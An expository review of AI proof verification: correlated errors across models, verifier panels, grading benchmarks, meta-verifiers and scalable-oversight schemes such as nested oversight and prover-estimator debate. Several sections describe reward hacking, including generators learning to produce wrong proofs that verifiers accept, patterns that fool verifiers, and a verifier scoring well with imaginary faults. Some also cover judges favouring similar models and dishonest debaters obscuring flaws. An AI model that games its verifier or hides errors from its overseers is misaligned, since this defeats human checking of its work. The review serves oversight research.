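The largest comparison of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the wrong answers had been random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement above the random rate is expected, but agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and architecture.

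Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The accuracy trend is bad news for panels, because people will choose the best available models as checkers. However, the models in both studies are now old, and picking an answer from a list is a different task from finding an error in a proof. Kim and colleagues' measure would be uninformative for yes-or-no verdicts, because two checkers that are both wrong about a proof must have given the same verdict. The relevant measure for a panel is how often its checkers are wrong about the same proof.

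Several measurements from 2026 address that more directly, though on other material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In about half of those unanimous errors, the models wrongly applied the label "contradiction", so they shared a specific bias as well as difficulty with some items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any one of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models were worth only 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

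*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) is the closest of these studies to proof checking. Combining three verifiers that differed only in their random training seed improved on the best single verifier by 1.2 percentage points. A more elaborate program that learned to combine nine verifiers' outputs reached only 52% accuracy, because the weaker verifiers diluted the evidence from the best one, which reached 59% alone.

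A single verifier's errors can also be correlated across answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a training method in which a model produces a group of answers to one question and a verifier marks them all. The verifier tended to mark whole groups correctly or incorrectly. The study could not separate the effect of the verifier itself from differences in difficulty between questions, but Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that difficulty alone would be enough to produce this pattern. In a proof search, taking a majority vote over more verifiers would not necessarily prevent such runs of errors.

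### Where the overlap comes from

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception that is common in that text can end up in many of them. Developers also often build one model from another, or train it on another's output (distillation), and the new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model that handles images and the text-only model it was built from chose the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. These relationships aren't always public. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

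Picking models from different companies can reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.34 for models from different families. A new family helped much more than a new prompt, but most of the overlap remained. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted in advance that errors would be more alike within a family or a style of prompt. Neither was enough to explain the similarity, and even on a dataset where family did matter, the ten models provided only as much evidence as 3.4 independent judges.

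Checkers given the same prompt can also share blind spots, because the prompt directs them all to the same features of a proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect the vast majority of reasoning errors in proofs, but only with prompts that made them check in different ways. Some of these prompts were so strict that models using them rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. Asking a model to look for something different probably helps more than rewording the same request, which may be why this result is more encouraging than those of the labelling studies.

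The most important overlap may be between the checker and the system that wrote the proof. Earlier research had found that language models tend to favour their own output. Goel and colleagues showed that they also favour the output of models that make similar mistakes. In their study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

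Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, which need not involve favouritism. But ignorance doesn't fully explain the problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source.

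A false acceptance rate measured on one model's proofs may therefore be too low for the proofs of a model more closely related to the checker. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of model and judge. None of these studies counted how often several AI verifiers miss the same wrong written proof, the figure that a panel's users need. A first estimate would not require a very large experiment. Given 1,000 proofs known to be wrong, two checkers that each miss 5.9% would both miss three or four if their errors were independent, and about 25 if they shared difficulties as in the worked example.

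## How well AI models judge written proofs, alone and in panels

An AI verifier is usually an ordinary language model working from written instructions, which include the problem and the candidate proof, define what counts as an error, and fix the form of the verdict. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that competed at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its verifier gives a proof 1 if nothing is wrong or missing, 0.5 if the argument is sound apart from small slips or gaps, and 0 if an error or gap is serious enough to invalidate it. Only a 1 counts as an acceptance. Olympiad graders use marks from 0 to 7, and Huang and colleagues treat anything below 7 as wrong. A lower threshold would accept more correct proofs, but also more wrong ones.

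The instructions must also specify how much a proof may leave out. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested seven AI judges on university-level proofs using two sets of marking rules, one of which lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. A proof that passes under those rules may fail under stricter ones, so an error rate is hard to interpret unless we know which rules the verifier applied.

Some verifiers also receive a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how much these help. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts marked the 48 resulting solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two experts agreed at 0.76. Even with the reference solution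 and marking scheme, none of the 14 models tested reached 0.70 against the experts. Without them, the best model scored 0.53, which is the relevant figure for research because a new theorem has no reference solution.

Another choice is how much of the proof to check at once. A model that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of every assumption over many pages. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model first rewrite the proof as blocks that each state their premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results the block relies on are correct. A final pass determines which of the reported problems are serious.

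In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model caught the error when the earlier result and the lemma's argument were isolated in one block. Rewriting a proof into blocks can introduce mistakes, so an optional extra pass compares the blocks with the original. Checking in small pieces can also make a verifier too strict. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, a judge that had to approve every step tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would have ignored.

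### What the grading tests found

The best-known tests date from 2025. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, with marks from human graders. Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to 80 competition problems, and people labelled every step as right or wrong. The Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of AI-written proofs from the same year, came with evidence that training can improve small models' grading.

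The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. Barkallah and colleagues note that Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a pattern across many models that may last longer: strong and weak models accepted correct proofs at almost the same rate, and differed mainly in how many wrong proofs they caught.

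These benchmarks are also limited by errors and disagreements in their human labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed ten IMO-GradingBench proofs that graders had marked correct but Gemini 3 Pro had rejected. They found critical errors in eight and judged the other two rejections baseless. When a verifier finds errors that the graders missed, the benchmark counts those findings as mistakes, so it can't measure that verifier's accuracy. Even careful experts differ on partial credit. In the olympiad test by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts gave the same mark to 58% of solutions and came within one point on 85%.

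In a closer comparison of four models from that test, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, out of seven, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. If marks decide which proofs to accept, generous marking is more dangerous than harsh marking because it can let wrong proofs through. Stronger models have appeared since, and errors that people plant may differ from those that AI systems make.

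Research papers are even harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these errors after eight runs, whether it read each paper whole or in blocks. It also reported several errors per paper that the authors had not disclosed, though some of those may be real.

They built a smaller test from AI-written solutions to research problems. Expert referees had examined these solutions, of which 13 contain a total of 24 errors and three are correct. GPT-5.5 caught 54% of the errors in a single reading of the whole proof and 66% in a single block-by-block reading. With either method, about three quarters of the errors it reported matched one that a referee had found. Another run of GPT-5.5 decided which ones matched. Three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often GPT-5.5 rejects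 correct proofs.

*LemmaBench* comes closest to measuring how often a proof accepted by an AI judge is correct. The judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs that various models wrote for 240 research-level lemmas. Experts read 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on the model that wrote them. If a judge accepts 10% of all proofs and a quarter of those are wrong, it has accepted only about 3% of the wrong proofs. The error rate among accepted proofs is much higher than 3% because so few of the proofs were correct to begin with.

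### One reading or several

Another reading helps only if it can find something the earlier ones missed. When Ospanov and colleagues had models mark each solution 16 times and took the most frequent mark, agreement with the experts improved by only about 5% over a single reading. They had set the models to vary little from run to run, which left little room for improvement. In the test on refereed research solutions, repeated readings of the whole proof caught almost no more errors, even though one complaint was enough to flag a proof. Repeated block-by-block readings raised the share of errors caught from 66% to 71%.

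"Pessimistic verification", which rejects a proof on a single objection, did better on olympiad problems. In Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini, each added reading, up to six, caught on average nearly three more wrong proofs per 100 and wrongly rejected about one more correct proof.

The gain was still much smaller than it would have been if the readings were independent. The model read each passage three times, once as part of the whole proof, once as part of a half and once as part of a quarter. If each reading independently missed 34% of errors, all three would miss about 4%. But 18% of the wrong proofs got through, which suggests that the model tends to miss the same errors repeatedly.

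Repeated checking can also improve proofs. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline in which a model writes a proof, a verifier lists its faults and the model revises it. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes verification repeatedly. With leading models of the time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Huang and colleagues later tried a similar loop with Gemini 3 Pro on the same problems and marked the results themselves. The model scored 13 out of 42 without a verifier, 17 when the verifier read each whole proof 12 times, and 22 with up to 15 readings of the proof and its parts. The last method also used about a quarter less computation than the 12 whole readings. Six problems are a small sample, but the result fits the other evidence that checking each part closely helps more than rereading the whole proof.

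Moshkov and colleagues varied the number and mix of verifiers. They used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, a version further trained on example proofs and verdicts, and a version trained to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a verifier's scores as rewards. Each version read 300 proofs eight times. For the true labels, they counted a proof as correct only if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it full marks. The reported rates imply that 123 proofs were correct and 177 wrong, and the counts and percentages below are also derived from those rates.

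| Verifiers | Acceptances needed | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 | 63% |
| Reward-trained | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 67% |
| Example-trained | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| General and example-trained | 16 of 16 | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| Reward-trained and example-trained | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 92% |
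| All three | 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Reward-trained and example-trained | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Reward-trained and example-trained | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 65% |

Adding the reward-trained version's eight readings to those of the example-trained version removed six of the eight remaining wrong proofs, but also 15 correct ones. Adding the general release as well removed two more correct proofs and no wrong ones. The value of a further reading therefore depends heavily on which model does it. Accepting proofs that up to two of the 16 readings rejected recovered 27 correct proofs but let in 28 wrong ones.

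The submitted system used the strict rule with the reward-trained and example-trained versions, even though this rejected 81% of the correct proofs. A false rejection usually only delays the search, because the system keeps the proof and tries to improve it, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

The table also gives a first idea of how often AI verifiers miss the same wrong written proofs. If the general and example-trained versions had erred independently, we would expect them to have accepted two or three of the same wrong proofs, but they accepted six. The reward-trained and example-trained versions accepted two of the same wrong proofs, compared with an expected one. All three versions accepted the same two wrong proofs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. These numbers are small, and Moshkov and colleagues chose the sample to include every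 proof that the submitted panel had accepted, which probably exaggerates the overlap. Acceptances of correct proofs also overlapped, with the submitted panel accepting 23, compared with about 14 expected under independence.

One of the two wrong proofs had only a minor formal slip, and the jury gave it six points. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. This proof had received full marks in all 24 readings.

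The jury consisted of AI models, so this test can't reveal errors that the jury shares with the verifiers. Human graders checked the system's proofs at the 2026 IMO. The strict panel accepted proofs for four of the six problems during the contest, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two, the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts, which received one point each. The system's own verifier and the outside jury both scored these attempts higher, putting the total at about 32 points instead of the official 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The jury's models came from three companies other than Nvidia, so using models from different developers did not remove the problem.

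### Research problems without an answer key

Unlike competition problems, open research problems aren't guaranteed to have a known solution or to be solvable in a few hours. In the Erdős trial, the verifier in Google DeepMind's Aletheia system approved answers to 212 of 700 problems, and mathematicians found 137 of those answers fundamentally flawed.

We can't calculate an ordinary false acceptance rate from this, because nobody graded the answers that the verifier rejected. But we can set a lower limit on the error rate of the whole search, in which the system could revise an answer until the verifier approved it. The mathematicians found 63 technically correct answers, which leaves 637 problems without a confirmed correct answer. The verifier approved a flawed answer to at least 137 of these, or more than one in five. Its error rate might be lower for a single reading.

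The human review also had limits. Most of the mathematicians were not experts in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27, accepting that some of their judgments might be wrong. Specialists then examined the 27 answers. Of the five mathematicians who graded the original answer to Erdős problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without details. They discussed the disagreement but did not resolve it.

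Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than on checking its correctness. Aletheia had not received the definitions used on the website that lists the problems, and it often used a different valid meaning for a technical term. Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, nine matched earlier solutions. The number that seemed new fell from nine to four, entirely because of what people found in the literature. A verifier that judges only whether each step follows would not have caught the overlap with earlier work.

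First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* (February 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organizers did not formally grade this round.

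In June, for the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. They recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

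The referees' reports help explain why such proofs are hard for an AI verifier. Solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". One relied on a false lemma and attributed it to papers that do not seem to contain it. Another set out to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Three of the systems were programs that call public models many times. They tried to check citations, but the referees still found many that were missing or wrong. More elaborate checking was also expensive. The three programs cost between about $1,000 and $4,800, compared with $117 in total for one prompt per problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

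*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported that another system, Ansatz, had passed all ten problems of the second batch. An AI verifier approved complete answers to nine of them, and the tenth pass is a partial result. One of the nine is a geometry problem on which none of the four refereed systems had made substantial progress. Ansatz may well be better than those systems, but its score depends on an AI verifier's approval and so is not comparable with scores from expert referees.

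When more of the proofs submitted to a verifier are correct, a proof it accepts is more likely to be correct, even if the verifier stays the same. If 70% of the proofs in the original worked example were correct instead of 10%, an accepted proof would have a 96% chance of being correct instead of 51%. However, mathematicians had already solved all of First Proof's problems, and their solutions to the second batch were at most eight pages long. A system that solves most such problems may still produce mostly wrong proofs of famous conjectures.

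### Training a generator against a verifier

Developers also use AI verifiers to train the models that write proofs. The model makes many attempts, the verifier scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored well. The model therefore learns to write whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong proofs whose errors the verifier misses.

Suppose that 10% of a model's proofs are correct, 81% have faults that the verifier always catches, and 9% have faults that it always misses. The verifier accepts all the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose the model is then trained until it writes only proofs that the verifier accepts, still with 10 correct proofs for every 9 wrong ones. This raises the share of correct proofs from 10% to 53%. But the verifier's false acceptance rate on this model's proofs also rises, from 10% to 100%, although the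 verifier hasn't changed. Because it now accepts everything the model writes, its approval no longer helps to separate correct proofs from wrong ones. In practice the ratio could also shift towards whichever kind of accepted proof is easier to produce, which on a hard problem may well be the wrong kind.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained against a verifier that scores individual steps. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in its score disappeared. Because rephrasing leaves the argument unchanged, much of the apparent improvement was in the wording. The survey also reports that, in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out their judgment, while verifiers trained only to classify answers resisted them well.

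Moshkov and colleagues report more encouraging results. As their model's reward rose during training, GPT-5.5, which did not supply the reward, also gave its proofs higher marks on 133 test problems. In a separate comparison on 30 problems, the three-model jury gave the system built on the reward-trained version 180 out of 210 points and the system built on the general release 162. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of one verifier. But all these graders were language models, and the IMO result shows that models from different companies can overrate the same flawed proofs.

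A similar problem can arise without training when a model keeps revising a proof until a verifier approves it. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and others on the "Cognitive Well", where the verifier misses the same basic mistake in a family of attempts. Dang and others addressed it by extracting individual claims from the proof and checking them in a fresh context, without the argument that had made them look plausible.

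### How quickly AI readers find real errors

Even a verifier whose approval means little can be very useful for finding errors. On November 20, 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

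The speed matters because a mathematician can check an objection without trusting the model that raised it, by looking at the step it points to and the reason it gives. Checking an approval of 940 pages would mean reading all of them. Vakil's note does not settle whether the problems are fatal or repairable, or how many false alarms the readers had to discard. The test on 100 research papers produced several unconfirmed complaints per paper, so a draft of this length could lead to a great many. Sorting through them still takes much less expert time than reading every page with equal care.

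## When one checker checks another

An AI verifier can check another model's objection to a proof, just as a mathematician can, and developers now build systems in which one model reviews another's review. How much this helps depends on whether the later checker sees only the previous checker's verdict, goes back to the original proof, or reads the previous checker's reasons.

### Passing on a verdict

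Suppose one checker reads a proof and gives the right verdict 95% of the time. A second program sees only that verdict and passes it on, but reverses it by mistake 5% of the time. Three more programs do the same in turn. Two reversals cancel out, so the final verdict is right if an even number of the five links made a mistake. If each of *n* links errs independently at a rate *e*, then:

chance that the final verdict is right = ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ

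With *e* at 5%, the verdict is right 95% of the time after one link, about 80% after five and 67% after ten. After 50 links it is hardly better than a coin toss.

The chain would do no better than its first checker, even if the later links never made a mistake. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that a report that depends on the proof only through an earlier verdict can't contain more information about the proof than that verdict.

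A later link in the chain can still make better use of a verdict by considering how likely it is to be right. When only 10 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct, a proof accepted by the checker in the original worked example has about a 9% chance of being correct. A program that used this figure could overrule every acceptance and be right 91% of the time. But it would reject the nine or ten correct proofs along with the 99 wrong ones, because it can't tell them apart.

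A language model can behave like one of these relays even when it has everything it needs to check for itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied AI judges that read other models' arguments before giving a verdict. In two of the model pairings it tested on programming problems, 92% to 100% of false acceptances came from shortcuts, most often the judge restating another model's claims as if that were verification. Reviewers also described 30% to 75% of one weak pairing's correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had not done the work that would justify them.

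### Reading the proof again

If every checker in a chain reads the original proof and ignores earlier verdicts, the chain is a panel, so a second independent acceptance still raises the figure in the worked example from 51% to 91%.

Showing the second checker the first verdict can undo much of that gain. If the second checker adopts the first verdict half the time and otherwise checks independently, it passes about 50 of the 90 wrong proofs that the first checker accepted, instead of nine. A proof that both accept then has only a 65% chance of being correct. It is therefore safer to hide earlier verdicts from a checker that is supposed to read the proof afresh.

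Good objections still have to be sorted from bad ones when the reviewer is a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared repeated review by the same model with review by another model, using AI-written outputs that weren't specifically proofs. About 25% of the errors reported in same-model reviews were real (374 of 1,480), compared with 28% in reviews by a different model (771 of 2,759). The reviewers' own severity labels helped somewhat. Of the errors labelled critical, 55% were real in same-model reviews and 37% in reviews by a different model (calculated from the published percentages).

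### Checking the reasons

A second-level verifier can do this sorting. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built after noticing a weakness in how it trained its first-level verifier. That verifier read proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. For each proof, it reported any faults and gave a score. Its reward depended on how close its score was to the experts', but not on whether the faults were real. It could therefore get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

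To correct this, experts also marked the verifier's reports on whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these marks from the problem, the proof and the report. They then trained the first verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that a correct score supported by imaginary faults earned little or nothing.

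The average mark for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave those marks, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so the real improvement may be smaller. The marks also measure the quality of the verifier's reasons, so their rise is not evidence that it accepted fewer wrong proofs.

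Better reasons can still improve a system that reads each proof many times. Under the strict rule, fewer than four in 100 correct proofs passed 64 independent readings with a 5% false rejection rate. Suppose a meta-verifier dismisses 90% of false objections and upholds 95% of real ones. About 73 in 100 correct proofs then pass. If each reading has only a 5% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof, the system finds and confirms that error about 96% of the time. Without the meta-verifier, the system would reject almost every proof, right or wrong. These figures assume the meta-verifier's mistakes are independent too, so a real system would gain less.

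Shao and colleagues used a similar procedure to label new proofs for training. The verifier produced several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier judged each report of a fault several times. A majority of those judgements decided whether the report was valid. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score. If no report identified a valid fault, the proof received full marks. All other proofs went to human experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

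The procedure filters out false objections, but it can't catch an error that every reading missed, because the meta-verifier examines only reports of a fault. In Moshkov and colleagues' test, an invalid symmetry argument passed all 24 readings, so the meta-verifier would have had no objection to examine.

The same idea can make a model more honest about its own proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof could receive 0.24 if it accurately explained the proof's flaws, but nothing if it called the proof correct. Human experts judged that the resulting model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved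 passed all 64 of its own checks, and it typically identified real faults in its other proofs.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a more recent test suite, gives the meta-verifier expert notes that mark the first fatal error in a wrong proof and any lesser, repairable errors. The meta-verifier compares these notes with the faults that a verifier named and looks for false objections. A verifier that rejects a wrong proof for the wrong reason gets no credit for finding the error. The comparison also supplies the reward for training verifiers. Expert notes are a firmer basis for grading a verifier than a model's unaided opinion of its objections, but they are available only for proofs that experts have already examined.

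An objection to a new proof is most useful if it comes with evidence that a weaker checker can assess. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls this evidence a witness, and counts an objection as valid only if a checker with limited resources upholds it. A witness might be a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction within the answer. If the objection is that the question is ambiguous, the witness can be two incompatible readings. It is much harder to supply a short witness for the claim that a long written proof contains no errors.

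A third model could judge the second, and the chain could continue from there. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this still holds at higher levels. It reports support from experiments with people and AI systems. But the easier task may also be narrower. Deciding whether an objection was rightly dismissed doesn't check the parts of the proof that nobody objected to. If the third model reads only the critiques, the data-processing inequality also means that its verdict can't contain more information about the proof than they do.

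### Using weak checkers to build trust in stronger ones

Chains may also have to bridge a difference in ability. A trusted system could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. They model each step as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Both have Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the guard's rating in the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, then:

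chance that the guard wins = 1 / [1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)]

An opponent 400 points ahead is therefore a ten-to-one favourite. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the guards' chances. Adding a step narrows the ability gap at each step but also creates another opportunity to fail.

More steps help when the game favours guards over equally capable opponents. Suppose this advantage is worth 800 points, the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first guard, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. One step then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 83%, five steps 88% and ten steps 85%. If the guard has no advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps do slightly worse. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage at equal ability and skill rises in this way.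 In their numerical tests, a single step also appears to be best when the opponent has the advantage.

The ratings were estimated from games between language models. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third judged which was right. More capable models were better judges but no better at persuading the judge. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. More capable models played both roles better, but they improved more as villagers.

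For an opponent 400 points more capable than the first guard, the model predicts a success rate of 51.7% in the debate game and 13.5% in Mafia, even with the best number of steps. A judge guessing at random would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. These percentages are weak evidence about today's proof checkers, because the AI models tested are now old, and Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that failures at different steps are independent. Multiplying the success rates of the steps is still relevant wherever trust in each checker depends on the one before it, although a formal proof about a checker can make a single step far more reliable than any in these games.

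### Debate before a weak judge

The judge could read everything in those debates, but the more ambitious purpose of debate is to settle arguments too long for the judge to read. Suppose one AI system defends a proof with a million steps and another says it has found an error. The defender states what the proof has established halfway through, and the challenger chooses the half it says contains the error. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about one step, which the judge can check.

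Debate works only if the challenger can find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the original theory of debate assumed two debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can tell which part is wrong.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which one to challenge. Experiments on debate have run into the same difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

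Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the challenger has to do. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then selects a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides it further. At the end, a person settles a question simple enough for a human to judge. The prover earns rewards for being right about whether the estimator's probabilities were too high or too low.

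Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably select a true claim, for which the estimate is off by ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. A prover that can't locate the flaw therefore gains very little by hiding it. In general, an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation can match a dishonest prover on average. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so each round can contain only a few.

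The protocol can also reject correct arguments. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of the studies found this.

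Proofs are less suited to this method because one wrong step can break them. If an argument has *q* parts and needs all of them, its conclusion can fail with probability up to *q*ε, so ρ equals *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol saves work over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than *q*. It therefore looks more promising for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

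An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Does doubt about the checkers ever end?

All of these arrangements end with a checker that nothing else checks. We could add another to check that one, but the new checker might be wrong too. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that if we followed this reasoning consistently, we would end up believing nothing.

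Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but pointed out that people make mistakes in applying them. We should therefore treat a mathematical result as only probable, and base our confidence on how often we have been wrong before. But our estimate of our reliability may also be wrong, so we have to allow for that, and then for mistakes in the allowance. Hume held that every new doubt weakens the original belief, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

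Hume didn't expect anyone to reach that point. He argued that human nature makes us form beliefs regardless of the sceptical argument, and took this as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason. In the same section, he observed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more confident still when friends approve it. Each review by the mathematician or a friend is a new check of the proof, whereas the regress only adds doubts about judgements people have already made.

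Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, reply that the usual mathematical version of the argument makes a mistake. It multiplies probabilities. If each judgement has a 99% chance of being right, for example, the product falls to 37% after 100 judgements and eventually approaches zero. But a proof can be correct even if our judgement of the person who checked it is wrong. Let *A* be the claim that the proof is correct and *B* the claim that supports it, such as that the checker is reliable. The law of total probability says:

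chance of *A* = (chance of *A* if *B* is true) × (chance of *B*) + (chance of *A* if *B* is false) × (chance that *B* is false)

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though the next claim is false. Suppose that each claim in the chain has a chance α of being true if the next claim is true, and β if the next claim is false. As the chain gets longer, the chance that *A* is true approaches β/(1 − α + β). With α at 0.99 and β at 0.04, this is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8.

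| Links in the chain | Chance of *A* if the last claim is true | Chance of *A* if the last claim is false | Result of multiplying 0.99 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| 10 | 92% | 32% | 90% |
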